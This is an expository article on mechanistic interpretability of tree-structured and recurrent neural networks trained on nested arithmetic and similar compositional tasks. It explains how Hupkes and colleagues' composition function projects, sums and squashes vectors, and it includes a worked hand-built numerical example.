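# Mechanistic interpretability of recursive networks trained on compositional tasks

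## Recursive networks, nested tasks and what an explanation must do

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its answers. Researchers look at the numbers the network passes from one step to the next and try to break the computation into stages a person can follow. A recursive network applies the same learned function repeatedly, feeding each result back in as input. These networks suit problems with parts inside parts, such as sentences with clauses inside clauses, computer programs and bracketed sums. Bracketed sums make good test cases because the right answer at each step is indisputable.

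A task is compositional when the answers for its parts, together with the way they combine, determine the answer for the whole. Bracketed arithmetic is an example. The expression (5 - (2 + 3)) equals 0, while ((5 - 2) + 3) equals 6, although the numbers and operators are in the same order. A network that ignored the brackets would have to get at least one of the two wrong. English is roughly compositional too, but it also has ambiguity and idiom. To study nesting on its own, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used a small language of bracketed arithmetic expressions. Their networks are the main worked case here.

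### Vectors, weights and training

A neural network handles only numbers, so every symbol has to become a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The simplest scheme gives each symbol its own position in the list, with a one there and zeros everywhere else. Another describes symbols by properties they share. Ferrone and Zanzotto (2017), in *Symbolic, Distributed and Distributional Representations for Natural Language Processing in the Era of Deep Learning*, give a toy example that counts vowels, consonants and non-letters, so that "mouse" becomes (3, 2, 0). This is more compact, and similar symbols can get similar vectors, but it can also lose information that a task needs. The toy code turns both the opening and the closing bracket into (0, 0, 1), so a network doing nested arithmetic couldn't tell them apart. In a trained network, training sets the numbers, and they need not correspond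 to any property that has a name. Ferrone and Zanzotto distinguish vectors in which each position has a specific meaning from vectors whose individual positions are obscure but which can still be decoded as a whole. The vectors in trained networks are usually of the second kind at best.

A weight matrix is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another, where each new entry is a weighted sum of the old ones. Networks usually add a constant vector, called the bias, and then apply a nonlinear function such as tanh, which maps any number to a value between -1 and 1. The hidden state is the vector of activations that the network carries from one step to the next.

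Training starts from random weights. The network produces an answer, the training program measures the error, and backpropagation works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce it. If training goes well, the answers are mostly right after many thousands of adjustments. Nobody specifies how the network should handle an inner bracket. Whatever procedure it ends up following is a by-product of getting final answers right, so that procedure still has to be explained.

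### Three ways for a network to be recursive

"Recursive" can refer to three rather different network designs. The abbreviation RNN is also ambiguous, because some authors use it for recursive networks and others for recurrent networks, which read a sequence.

**Over a supplied tree.** A tree network takes a tree along with the expression and works from the leaves upwards. Wherever parts combine, it applies its composition function, the learned function that turns the vectors of the parts into the vector of the whole. In the simplest version, which Hupkes and colleagues used, this is

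p = tanh(W[x₁; x₂; x₃] + b)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the vectors of the left part, the operator and the right part, each with d numbers. The semicolons join them end to end into one vector of 3d numbers. The weight matrix W has d rows and 3d columns, so its product with that vector has d numbers, as does the bias b. The function tanh acts on each number separately, and p is the vector for the bracketed whole.

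For (5 - (2 + 3)), the network first combines the vectors for 2, plus and 3 into a vector p. It then combines the vectors for 5 and minus with p, using the same W and b, to produce a vector that represents the entire expression. A further layer turns this vector into an answer. p must have the same number of components as each x so that it can be used as an input.

Hupkes and colleagues set d to 2, so W has twelve numbers and b has two. The network uses the same fourteen numbers for every combination, at every depth of nesting. The function is small enough to draw on paper, which let them split it into steps they call project, sum and squash. The brackets determine the tree but do not appear in the equation. An ordinary symbolic program supplies the tree and selects what to combine next.

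**Over a sequence of symbols.** A sequential network gets no tree. It reads one symbol at a time, brackets included, so that (5 - (2 + 3)) is nine symbols long instead of five. The simple recurrent network (SRN), which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, computes at each step t

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

where xₜ is the vector of the current symbol, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state from the step before, and U is a second weight matrix. W, U and b stay the same from the first symbol to the last. Anything about the earlier symbols that will matter later has to be somewhere in h. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds gates, numbers between 0 and 1 which the network computes afresh at each step and which control how much of the old state survives and how much gives way to new content.

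In the 2019 lecture slides *Tree Recursive Neural Networks, Constituency Parsing, and Sentiment*, Manning notes that recurrent networks, which read in order, cannot capture a phrase without also capturing the context before it, and that their final vector often captures too much of the last words. In the arithmetic case, a recurrent network's hidden state after "2 + 3" also carries whatever the network has kept of "5 -". A tree network computes the same vector for (2 + 3) wherever the bracket occurs. Unlike a recurrent network, it therefore gives investigators a vector for each part of the expression that is unaffected by the surrounding context.

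**Over repeated passes.** A looped network passes its whole internal state through the same block of layers several times before it answers. The entire expression goes in at the start, and each pass can update the state at every position at once. The network therefore repeats a pass over all positions, whereas a tree network repeats a step for each node and a sequential network repeats a step for each symbol. The design doesn't tie a pass to a level of bracketing. One pass might evaluate one level, in which case (5 - (2 + 3)) would need two, or the passes might do something with no neat symbolic counterpart. Looped transformers, which are built from the kind of layer used in today's language models, are networks of this type.

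### Where the tree network came from

The early history of these networks is closely tied to a dispute about the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks, then called connectionist models, were the wrong sort of thing to explain thought. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they called systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorizing an enormous phrase book could know one of these sentences without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that the two sentences, and the two thoughts, consist of the same parts, and that each part makes about the same contribution to the meaning wherever it appears.

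A symbol-processing machine is systematic by design, because its complex expressions contain their parts. If "A&B" is on its tape, so is "A". In a network where one node stands for A&B and another for A, a causal connection may run from one to the other, but neither contains the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a symbol-processing machine, but in that case the symbols, not the network, explain the behaviour. Critics therefore had to show systematic behaviour in a network that did not merely implement a symbol system.

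Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* addressed it the same year with the recursive auto-associative memory, which later authors mostly cite from his 1990 article. A compressor maps two vectors of k numbers to one vector of k numbers, and a reconstructor maps that vector back to an approximation of the original two. The two parts are trained together. A compressed vector can then be paired with another vector and compressed again, up to the top of a tree, so that one vector of fixed size represents the whole tree. The reconstructor unpacks it from the top down.

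Pollack used a 16-number version to encode propositions such as "Mary loved John". He then trained a second small network to turn the vector for "X loved Y" into the vector for "Y loved X" without unpacking it. He trained it on 12 of the 16 possible pairs, and it got the other four right. Four test cases are thin evidence, and Pollack acknowledged that the memory itself was limited. A 10-number version that had learned a handful of syntactic trees could represent just 32 new ones. A few years later, *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) counted his model among several proposed answers to the challenge, and found it generally unclear whether they answered it.

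Goller and Kuchler (1996), in *Learning task-dependent distributed representations by backpropagation through structure*, next dropped the requirement that the tree be recoverable. They trained a network to classify logical terms, for instance by whether a term contained a certain smaller term, and let the vectors adapt to that task alone. In their training method, the error starts at the top of the tree and splits among the children at each node. A node that produces its own output adds the error from that output to the error from its parent. Because every node shares the same W, the correction to W is the sum of the corrections from all the nodes.

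The training task affects what an investigator should look for inside a network. Pollack's memory has to keep (2 + 3) and (1 + 4) distinct so that it can rebuild them, but a network that only has to give the value of the sum can use the same vector for both. Ferrone and Zanzotto distinguish composability, where the basic parts can be recovered from the composed vector, from compositionality, where the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts. A network trained on arithmetic needs only compositionality, so an investigator may fail to find the 2 and the 3 in the vector for (2 + 3) even when the network and the analysis are both sound.

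By 2010 the tree network had the form that the arithmetic studies adopted. Socher, Manning and Ng (2010), in *Learning Continuous Phrase Representations and Syntactic Parsing with Recursive Neural Networks*, wrote the equation with two children instead of three and applied it to English sentences. Earlier networks of this type had needed another program to supply the tree. Theirs built the tree itself by scoring every pair of neighbours, merging the pair with the highest score, and repeating until one vector was left. On newspaper sentences of up to 15 words, the plain version recovered phrase boundaries with a score of 76.55 out of 100. A version with context words, category labels and a search over whole trees scored 92.06, slightly below the standard Stanford parser's 93.98. In 2019 Manning judged that a single weight matrix captures some phenomena but is not adequate for more complex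 composition or for parsing long sentences. Fourteen numbers therefore suffice for sums partly because of the nature of the task.

### Which procedure, and how the weights carry it out

Which procedure a trained network follows is a different question from how its weights carry out that procedure, though the two are easily confused. Hupkes and colleagues call them the "what" and the "how".

In a tree network the architecture settles most of the "what". The network must deal with (2 + 3) before it can deal with the subtraction, because the vector for (2 + 3) is one of the inputs to the subtraction. Something does remain open, namely what that vector represents. It could be the value 5, or the 2 and the 3 still side by side, or some rougher quantity that happens to be good enough for the task. But the order of work is fixed, and most of the effort goes into finding out how W and b do the arithmetic.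 (This holds only if the tree comes from outside. A network that builds its own tree, like the one of Socher and colleagues, has its order of work to explain as well.)

Both questions are open for a sequential network. Two people can work out (5 - (2 + 3)) from left to right in different ways. One sets aside "5 minus", adds 2 and 3, and then goes back to subtract. The other keeps a running total of 5, then 3, then 0, and remembers that the minus before the bracket turns the plus inside it into a subtraction. Hupkes and colleagues call these the recursive and the cumulative strategy. Both give the right answer to every expression in the language, so you cannot tell which one a network uses from its correct answers alone. But they hold different numbers in memory. Just after reading the 2, the first person has a current result of 2 and a stored 5, while the second has a running total of 3.

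The distinction is close to one that the vision scientist David Marr drew in *Vision* (1982). Marr separated three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system: what it computes and why, which representations and steps it uses, and what physical machinery carries out those steps. For nested arithmetic, the top level is simple because the task's designer decides that each expression maps to its value. The recursive and cumulative strategies are rival accounts at the middle level. Weights and activations belong at the bottom level, although they are abstract numbers that any computer can process, whereas Marr had neurons and hardware in mind.

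Fodor and Pylyshyn also insisted on distinguishing levels of explanation, and their point applies here. A machine made only of weighted sums and tanh can follow a symbolic procedure, just as a pocket calculator made of transistors does. Continuous values in W are therefore no evidence against a symbolic account one level up. Conversely, establishing that a network keeps a running total doesn't explain how its weights do the subtraction.

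### Three demands on an explanation

Fodor and Pylyshyn also pointed out that a network goes through the same transitions whatever labels people write next to the nodes in its diagram. This applies directly to interpretability, where anyone who labels a hidden state "running total" needs some evidence that it works as one. An explanation of a trained network has to meet three demands.

**It fits the internal states.** If the network keeps a running total, its hidden state just after the 2 in (5 - (2 + 3)) should encode 3, and the running total should likewise be encoded at every step of thousands of other expressions. The usual check is to train a small model, called a diagnostic classifier or probe, to predict the value from the hidden state. But a hidden state can contain information that the network never uses, and Hupkes and colleagues warn that a more complex classifier may pick up such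 features.

**It predicts what interventions do.** Suppose a sequential network has read "(5 - (2", and an experimenter overwrites the part of the hidden state that supposedly holds the running total with the same part from a run on "(8 - (1". The total should change from 3 to 7, and after the remaining "+ 3))" the network should answer 4 instead of 0. On the recursive account, the experimenter would instead swap the total inside the bracket, replacing 2 with 1, and the answer should be 1. In a tree network, swapping the whole vector for (2 + 3) tests very little, because the parent node receives nothing else from that side and the swap amounts to feeding in a different expression. The informative experiments change only part of the vector.

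An explanation should predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, including its errors. The new inputs should include expressions longer and more deeply nested than any in training. Errors are harder to predict because an exact symbolic procedure makes none, so the explanation needs an added assumption about what goes wrong, for example that each step is slightly inaccurate or that stored items fade. The first assumption fits the tree network of Hupkes and colleagues fairly well. Its errors grow with the depth of the tree, whether the nesting is on the left or the right, as expected if each use of the composition function adds a small error.

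The GRU's results are harder to explain. Hupkes and colleagues found that the cumulative strategy matched its hidden states much better than the recursive one did. The cumulative strategy has to retrieve remembered operators when an expression continues after a closing bracket, as in ((5 - 2) + 3), but not when all the brackets close at the end, as in (5 - (2 + 3)). If memory were the weak point, expressions that nest to the left should therefore be harder, but the GRU performed far worse on those that nest to the right. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that it follows the cumulative strategy only roughly, and they left the reason for the mismatch open.

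## Choosing a nested task and checking that the network has learned it

To find out what a hidden state represents, an investigator needs something to compare it with, which most language tasks don't offer. When a network that classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable processes the phrase "not exactly dull", nobody can say what number its hidden state should encode. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) chose an artificial language for this reason in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, the first version of the arithmetic study. They argued that a single number or class usually can't sum up the meaning of a sentence, and that tasks like sentiment analysis obscure how a network combines the parts. In arithmetic, a probe has a correct target at every node of the tree.

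### The arithmetic language

The vocabulary has 25 words: the integers from -10 to 10, plus, minus and the two brackets. A negative number such as -7 is a single word. An integer on its own is an expression, and the 21 integers make up the set L1. Any two expressions with an operator between them and brackets around them form a larger expression. Lk is the set of expressions containing k integers, so combining an expression from Lm with one from Ln gives a member of L(m+n). For example, (5 - (2 + 3)) belongs to L3. The experiments use L1 to L9.

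These sets grow quickly. L2 has 882 expressions and L3 has 74,088. L9 has 1,430 ways to place the brackets and roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ expressions, so a training set can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

If plus were the only operator, the brackets would make no difference and a network could just add up the numerals. With minus, the sign of each numeral depends on the brackets. A numeral counts as negative when it is in the right-hand operand of an odd number of minuses. So (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)) equals 8 - 5 + 7 + 2, which is 12.

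Even with minus in the language, brackets often don't change the answer. In L3, they matter only when they enclose the second operation and the first operator is a minus. If both bracketings and both operators are equally common, a network that ignored brackets and worked from left to right would get at least three quarters of L3 right. A good average on short expressions is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to use brackets. Veldhoen and colleagues also tested two sets called L9L, where all the nesting is on the left, and L9R, where it is all on the right.

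### How the networks did

For the 2018 version, Hupkes and colleagues trained their networks on 3,000 expressions from each of L1, L2, L4, L5 and L7 and tested them on L1 to L9. L3 and L6 tested how well the networks handled lengths between the training lengths, and L8 and L9 tested longer ones. Each word started as a random vector of two numbers, which training adjusted along with the weights.

The tree networks learned to compare two expressions. The same composition function processed both, and a classifier on top predicted whether the first was smaller than, equal to or larger than the second, so the networks never received a numerical value as a target. The sequential networks had 15 hidden units and learned to output an expression's value, with squared error as the loss. Their input included the brackets, so an L9 expression was 33 words long for them and 17 for a tree network.

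Six of the eight tree networks reached an accuracy between 0.98 and 0.99 on expressions up to L9, and the other two stayed at chance. Hupkes and colleagues also trained 20 SRNs and 20 GRUs, each with its own starting weights and its own sample of expressions. Three SRNs had large errors even on L3, and it was unclear how far the other 17 had learned to use the brackets. Most GRUs generalised well, and their error rose slowly with expression length.

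To compare the tree network with the others, the researchers froze the best tree network and trained a small extra network to read values out of its vectors. The tree network's error rose smoothly with expression length, and it generalised better than the best GRU. Part of any such rise occurs because longer expressions have more widely spread values. If every numeral is equally likely, a network that always answered 0 would have a mean squared error of 110 on L3 and 330 on L9. A network could therefore triple its squared error between L3 and L9 without getting worse relative to that spread.

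Length is also only part of what makes an expression hard. A fully left- or right-nested L9 expression is eight levels deep, while a balanced one is only four. But depth alone can't explain why the GRU has particular trouble with right-nested expressions, since left-nested ones of the same length are equally deep.

Paperno (2018), in *Limitations in learning an interpreted language with recurrent models*, found a starker asymmetry in a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a gated sequential network similar to the GRU. His language names four people and gives each a child, a parent, a friend and an enemy at random. "Ann's child's friend" nests to the left and "the friend of the child of Ann" nests to the right. The LSTM was perfect on unseen left-nesting phrases, but never got above 26 percent on right-nesting ones, where guessing gives 25. In a left-nesting phrase, the network only has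 to remember one person at a time, first Ann, then her child, then the child's friend. In a right-nesting phrase, it reads "friend" and "child" before it has anyone to apply them to. The perfect scores also depended on a curriculum that introduced longer phrases gradually. Without it, the LSTM was around chance on left-nesting phrases too.

### Length generalisation as an entry test

Before analyzing a network's internals, researchers should check that it has learned something more general than its training examples. A widely used criterion comes from *Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics* (Bowman, Potts and Manning, 2014), which tested tree networks on logical entailment. The networks received two sentences built from six variables and the words "and", "or" and "not", and had to name the relation between them from seven possibilities, including equivalence, entailment and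 contradiction. Training used pairs with at most four logical operators per sentence, and testing used sentences with up to twelve. The plain tree network was more than 98 percent accurate on short unseen pairs, and its accuracy declined gradually on sentences longer than those in training.

Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-Structured Composition in Neural Networks without Tree-Structured Architectures*, added an LSTM that read the brackets as words, and they explained how to interpret the change in accuracy as sentences get longer. An abrupt drop just past the longest training examples means the network relies on particular sentence structures it has seen, while a gradual decline means it has learned a more general way to interpret the language. They didn't require perfect accuracy, because any network that stores sentences in vectors of fixed size and limited precision will make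 mistakes at some length.

When the training examples had at most four operators, the LSTM's accuracy dropped by 10 percent between four operators and five, while the worst tree network lost 4.4 percent. When the training examples had up to six operators, the LSTM's accuracy dropped by only 3 percent past the cutoff. Because an LSTM can look much better or worse depending on its training data, it makes little sense to say that LSTMs in general pass or fail.

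An abrupt fall in accuracy is good evidence that a network has no general procedure, but a gradual decline is weaker evidence that it has one. The decline could also come from a network that handles familiar fragments correctly and makes more mistakes as unfamiliar ones become more common. This is a concern for the arithmetic study because its longest test expressions have only two more numerals than its longest training expressions.

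Later work tested much further from the training data. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on expressions with one or two levels of nesting and tested them at every depth from 3 to 30. Their 280-parameter transformer made no errors. For comparison, they trained ordinary looped transformers on the same fully bracketed expressions. The ones with learned position codes got every held-out Boolean formula right at depth 2 but only 55 percent right at depth 3, where guessing gives 50. In arithmetic modulo 10, where only the last digit of a result counts, their accuracy fell from 100 percent to 10 percent, which is chance. Testing only at depth 2 would have missed these failures.

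Input length and nesting depth also need separate tests. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a transformer that had 100 percent accuracy on flat inputs of 1,000 symbols but 0 percent on ((id)), which has five symbols. With more deeply nested training examples, the transformer handled purely nested inputs up to seven levels deep, but its accuracy on inputs of 1,000 symbols fell to about 75 percent.

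A network that fails such a test may not have learned a general procedure, and an accurate account of it may amount to a list of the structures it handles and the shortcuts it takes on the rest. Probing it for the value of each bracket could be misleading. At the depths it was trained on, its answers are right and its hidden states may well encode the right intermediate values, so a probe could seem to confirm a procedure that fails one level deeper. Studying why a network fails is reasonable, but the hypotheses should then be about shortcuts. Veldhoen and colleagues measured performance mainly to identify which of their networks had learned the task well enough to be worth analysing.

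### What other nested tasks make it possible to test

The main candidate tasks differ in the values their subexpressions can take, and so in what an investigator can look for inside the network.

| Task | Example | Answer | What a part contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic language | (5 - (2 + 3)) | 0 | An integer, with a range that grows with length |
| Logical entailment | "not p₃" and "p₃" | Negation | The set of truth assignments that make it true |
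| ListOps | [MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0] | 9 | A digit from 0 to 9 |
| Boolean formulas | (1 ∧ 0) | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Bracket languages | (()()) | Balanced | No value, only a change in which brackets are open |

The arithmetic language is well suited to experiments that swap internal states. Adding one to any numeral changes the answer by exactly one, up or down, so an intervention on an intermediate value should always have a visible and predictable effect. The drawback is that using only plus and minus also makes the running-total strategy possible.

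The values also have no fixed limit, which complicates the task. An L9 expression, for example, can evaluate to anything from -90 to 90. *Learning neuro-symbolic convergent term rewriting systems* (2025) adds multiplication and reduces intermediate results modulo 100 to keep them manageable. This helps distinguish trouble with nesting from trouble with numbers larger than any in training.

Nangia and Bowman (2018) designed the ListOps dataset for networks that have to work out each list's parse tree themselves. Each list starts with an operation and contains digits or further lists. The operations are MAX, MIN, MED (the median) and SUM_MOD (the last digit of the sum). The answer is always a single digit, so the network chooses among ten classes. The dataset has 90,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples.

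On ListOps, a sequential network has to remember more than a single running result. Halfway through a nested expression, several lists are open, and the network needs the operation and the result so far for each one, so the amount to remember grows with depth. Nangia and Bowman found that a gated tree network with 128 dimensions reached 98.7 percent accuracy when they supplied the correct tree, while an LSTM with 1,024 dimensions reached 74.4 percent. ListOps is therefore a good choice for testing whether a sequential network can keep track of several unfinished computations.

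This task is harder to use in swapping experiments. In the example in the table, the inner list has the value 4, but the answer would be 9 whatever digit the inner list produced. If an experimenter changes the network's internal value for that list and the answer stays the same, the network may not be using the value, or it may be computing MAX correctly. The experimenter has to pick inputs where the inner value affects the answer. Boolean formulas raise the same problem, since "0 and anything" is 0. Their values are also only 0 or 1, so a probe that guessed at random would be right about half the time.

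The entailment language is at the other extreme. Its six variables allow 64 combinations of true and false, and a sentence can be true in any subset of them, so a sentence vector may in principle have to distinguish 2⁶⁴ possibilities. The language tests whether a network can represent complicated meanings, but it makes the representation much harder to interpret. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2014 that inspecting the parameters in straightforward ways gave little insight into how their networks encoded the logic.

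Expressions in bracket languages have no values, so a network only has to judge whether the brackets balance, or which closing bracket can come next. It can do this by counting the open brackets if there is only one type, but with several types it also has to remember their order. These languages can show whether a network keeps track of structure, but not how it combines the values of parts.

Published depths are not always comparable, even for the same task, because papers measure depth differently. Nangia and Bowman report an average depth of 9.6 for ListOps, which is the depth of a typical symbol in a tree that adds a level for each successive item in a list. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) counts only the operations along the longest chain of nesting, and its training expressions have depths from 1 to 5.

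### Choices in the training set-up

A network that builds its own tree gives researchers more to study than one that receives the tree with its input, but it may not learn the task. Nangia and Bowman tried two such designs on ListOps, which reached best scores of 64.8 and 61.0 percent, below the LSTM, which uses no tree.

A network with few dimensions is easier to inspect. Plots were enough for the tree network's two dimensions, but Hupkes and colleagues had to develop other methods for the GRU's 15. More parameters can also produce less general solutions. In the 2014 entailment experiment, a composition function with about eight times as many parameters as the plain one was more accurate on short expressions, but its accuracy declined faster on long ones. Bowman and colleagues suggested that it had learned many specific tree shapes directly. The larger network also had weaker regularisation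 (a penalty on large weights), so its size may not be the only reason for the faster decline.

The training objective affects what the vectors need to contain. To compare single integers, a network could use any code that preserves their order. To compare sums and differences, it must also represent the distances between numbers correctly. This may be why values could be read out of a tree network trained only on comparisons.

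Another option is to train on the intermediate values. *The Confidence Shortcut* does this with ListOps by training the network to output the value of every operation, inner ones first. For SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)) the target is 2730, because the first MIN gives 2, MAX gives 7, the second MIN gives 3 and SUMMOD gives 0. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) found that training on observable intermediate steps made learning more robust and greatly reduced the number of examples needed. The drawback for interpretability is that finding an intermediate value inside a network is less informative when the network was trained to output that value. Final answers are the better training signal for studying what procedure a network learns by itself.

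### Random seeds and the best run

A random seed sets each training run's initial weights and often the order or choice of examples, so two runs of the same program can end up with different solutions. The two tree networks that performed at chance are an obvious case, but differences between successful runs can be harder to notice.

In Paperno's experiments, success depended partly on the random seed. He trained the LSTM on all the short phrases plus a share of the three-word ones, such as "Ann's child's friend", and tested it on the rest. Four runs in ten were perfect with 60 percent of the three-word phrases in training, and nine in ten with 80 percent. When he left out all the three-word phrases, none of 1,000 seeds generalised. Running more seeds can show how often a network finds a solution, but it doesn't make up for missing training data.

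Networks with similar scores may have learned different procedures. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports training runs that were consistently accurate on familiar kinds of input but behaved very differently on unfamiliar ones. Some runs settled on a hierarchical rule, some settled on a rule based on word order, and others kept switching between the two during training. If a run keeps switching, what an investigator finds could depend on when training stops.

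Hupkes and colleagues analysed only their best-performing networks. This is a sensible start because the best network is the most likely to have a clean solution, but it may not be typical. On ListOps, for example, Nangia and Bowman trained each of their tree-building designs four times. For one design, the match with the correct trees ranged from 18.5 to 71.1 out of 100, with an average of 39.8. The trees from different runs agreed with each other about as well as random trees do, yet anyone who looked only at the best run would have concluded that this design mostly recovers the right structure.

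In the arithmetic study, Veldhoen and colleagues reported that performance was comparable across runs, except for the SRNs. However, these experiments don't show whether the other five successful tree networks combine numbers in the same way as the best one, or whether most GRUs keep something like a running total. Finding out would require repeating the analysis on every run that passes the entry test and reporting how many fit the explanation.

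## Splitting the composition function into project, sum and squash

Hupkes and colleagues split the composition function of their best tree network into three steps, project, sum and squash, and plotted what each step does to the vectors to find out how the network does arithmetic. The analysis first appeared in Sara Veldhoen's 2015 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, *Semantic Adequacy of Compositional Distributed Representations*, and Veldhoen and colleagues published it the following year.

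### Separating the three inputs

With two numbers in every vector, the matrix W in p = tanh(W[x₁; x₂; x₃] + b) has two rows and six columns. The two columns on the left only ever multiply the numbers of the left part, the two in the middle multiply those of the operator, and the two on the right multiply those of the right part. Cutting W into three square blocks, WL, WM and WR, therefore leaves the result unchanged:

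p = tanh(WL·x₁ + WM·x₂ + WR·x₃ + b)

The "project" step multiplies each input by its block, which moves the input to a new position in the plane. The "sum" step adds the three new positions and the bias. The "squash" step applies tanh to each coordinate of the total.

This rewriting is exact and works in any number of dimensions. *Compositionality for Recursive Neural Networks* (2019) gives the usual form for two inputs of n numbers each. Its matrix has n rows and 2n columns and splits into two square blocks in the same way. Every network of this type allows the split, so the algebra alone doesn't explain how a particular one does arithmetic, and the explanation has to come from where the projections land.

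The split shows that the squash step must handle the difficult part of composition, which is making the operator's effect depend on the numbers. Before tanh, each input contributes independently of the others, so without tanh, changing a plus to a minus would shift the result by the same amount whatever the numbers were. But 5 + 3 and 5 - 3 differ by 6, while 5 + 1 and 5 - 1 differ by 2.

Repplinger, Beinborn and Zuidema (2018), in *Vector-space models of words and sentences*, describe a similar weakness in additive models of phrase meaning. The vector for "brown" reflects brown dogs and brown houses as well as brown cows, so adding it to the vector for "cow" also adds information about dogs and houses. One remedy they discuss is to multiply the vectors component by component, so that a zero in one vector cancels the matching component of the other. The tree network's tanh can also remove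 a component, although the network never multiplies one input by another.

### What the trained network does

In plots of the trained network, the vectors of the numerals lie along a diagonal in no apparent order. Their projections are much tidier, with WL putting the numerals on one line and WR putting them on another, almost at right angles to the first. A numeral's projected position therefore depends on which side of the operator it is on as well as on its value. WM sends plus and minus to roughly opposite positions.

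The network adds the projections and the bias, and the sum lies near one of the two axes, depending on the operator. In the 2018 paper, a plus gives a point near the horizontal axis with a large horizontal coordinate, and a minus gives a point near the vertical axis.

The function tanh hardly changes numbers close to zero, but it maps large positive numbers to nearly 1. For example, tanh(0.05) is 0.04996, while tanh(4) and tanh(5) are both within 0.001 of 1. The squash step therefore leaves the small coordinate almost unchanged and turns the large one into roughly 1, whatever its exact size. Hupkes and colleagues plotted the vectors of 2,000 expressions from L9 and found that they form two lines. Expressions whose final operation is an addition all have a horizontal coordinate of about 1 and differ in the vertical one. For subtractions, the vertical coordinate is about 1 and the horizontal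 one varies.

In 2016, Veldhoen and colleagues described the opposite arrangement, with plus near the vertical axis and minus near the horizontal one. Their text and one plot's caption are inconsistent about which line belongs to which operator, but the caption fits the rest of their account. The two papers may well show different training runs, since they report accuracies of 0.97 in 2016 and at least 0.98 in 2018.

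Both arrangements work equally well. Because tanh acts on both coordinates in the same way, swapping them throughout the network leaves its function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of either coordinate throughout, because tanh(-z) = -tanh(z). Two orders and four combinations of signs give eight versions of every two-dimensional solution. Comparing training runs therefore requires aligning their coordinates first, or equivalent solutions can look different.

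### Why this adds and subtracts

Suppose the left part has the value v and the right part has the value w. Suppose also that WL sends the left part to av(1, 1) and WR sends the right part to aw(1, -1), where a is a small scale factor. These two directions are at right angles. Adding the projections gives

(a(v + w), a(v - w))

The horizontal coordinate now holds the sum and the vertical coordinate holds the difference, so the network computes both answers before the operator has any effect. The operator then adds a large number to one coordinate, which pushes it into the flat part of tanh and erases the answer it held. For an addition, the operator erases the difference and leaves the sum.

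The bias b also contributes to this. Adding the same vector to both operators' projections and subtracting it from b would change nothing, so only the sum of each operator's projection and b matters. The opposite positions of plus and minus are therefore less significant than they look. Each operator's projection, when added to b, has to leave one coordinate near zero and make the other large.

### A hand-built example

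The following network is an illustration with round numbers. Its weights are not those of the trained network.

- WL has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1).
- WR has the rows (1, 1) and (-1, -1).
- The bias b is (0.5, 2.5).
- After projection, plus contributes (-2.5, 2.5) and minus contributes (2.5, -2.5).

The vector of a numeral v can be any two numbers that add up to 1 + 0.01v, so the vector for 2 could be (0.40, 0.62). Subtracting 1 from the sum of any vector's two coordinates and dividing the result by 0.01 gives its value. The numerals include the extra 1 to match the phrases, whose flattened coordinate always adds about 1 to the total.

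For (2 + 3), the coordinates of 2 add up to 1.02, so WL sends it to (1.02, 1.02). Those of 3 add up to 1.03, so WR sends it to (1.03, -1.03). The two projections add up to (2.05, -0.01). Plus and the bias together add (-2, 5), giving (0.05, 4.99). Applying tanh turns this into (0.04996, 0.99991), which reads as 4.99.

For (5 - (2 + 3)), the network uses the vector for (2 + 3) as its right-hand input. Its coordinates add up to 1.04987, so WR maps it to (1.04987, -1.04987), while WL maps 5 to (1.05, 1.05). These sum to (2.09987, 0.00013). The minus operator and the bias add (3, 0), giving (5.09987, 0.00013). Applying tanh gives (0.99993, 0.00013), which is read out as 0.006, compared with the correct answer of 0.

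The value of (2 + 3) is slightly too low for two reasons. The surviving coordinate shrinks a little because tanh is not quite linear near zero, which lowers the value by about 0.004. The flattened coordinate stops just short of 1, which lowers it by about another 0.009. The second operation subtracts the bracket, so the error from the first operation changes sign and partly cancels the new error.

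The result depends heavily on the size of the operator's contribution. If plus contributes only (-1.5, 1.5) and minus only (1.5, -1.5), with a bias of (-0.5, 1.5) to keep the surviving coordinate near zero, the coordinate that the network should erase is about 3 instead of 5. The tanh of 3 is 0.995, which is 0.005 short of 1. One unit of value takes up only 0.01, so this gap causes an error of half a unit at every operation.

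| Expression | Correct value | Push of 2.5 | Push of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + 3) | 5 | 4.99 | 4.49 |
| (5 - (2 + 3)) | 0 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| (10 + 10) | 20 | 19.73 | 19.24 |
| Nine 1s nested to the left, + and - alternating | 1 | 0.93 | -2.98 |
| Nine 1s nested to the right, - throughout | 1 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

### Feeding the result back in

In the trained network, the word vectors for numerals lie on their diagonal, while the phrase vectors lie on a horizontal and a vertical line near the edge of the range of tanh. A network could add single numerals perfectly and still fail on nested expressions, because its own results would be unlike any vectors it could add.

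To check whether the network can reuse its own results, Hupkes and colleagues projected the vectors of the 2,000 L9 expressions as if they were inputs to a further operation. WL and WR sent them to the same lines as left-hand and right-hand numerals, respectively. The network can therefore, in principle, keep using its own results indefinitely. Recursion in this kind of network requires the projections to bring words and phrases together, but their original vectors can lie anywhere.

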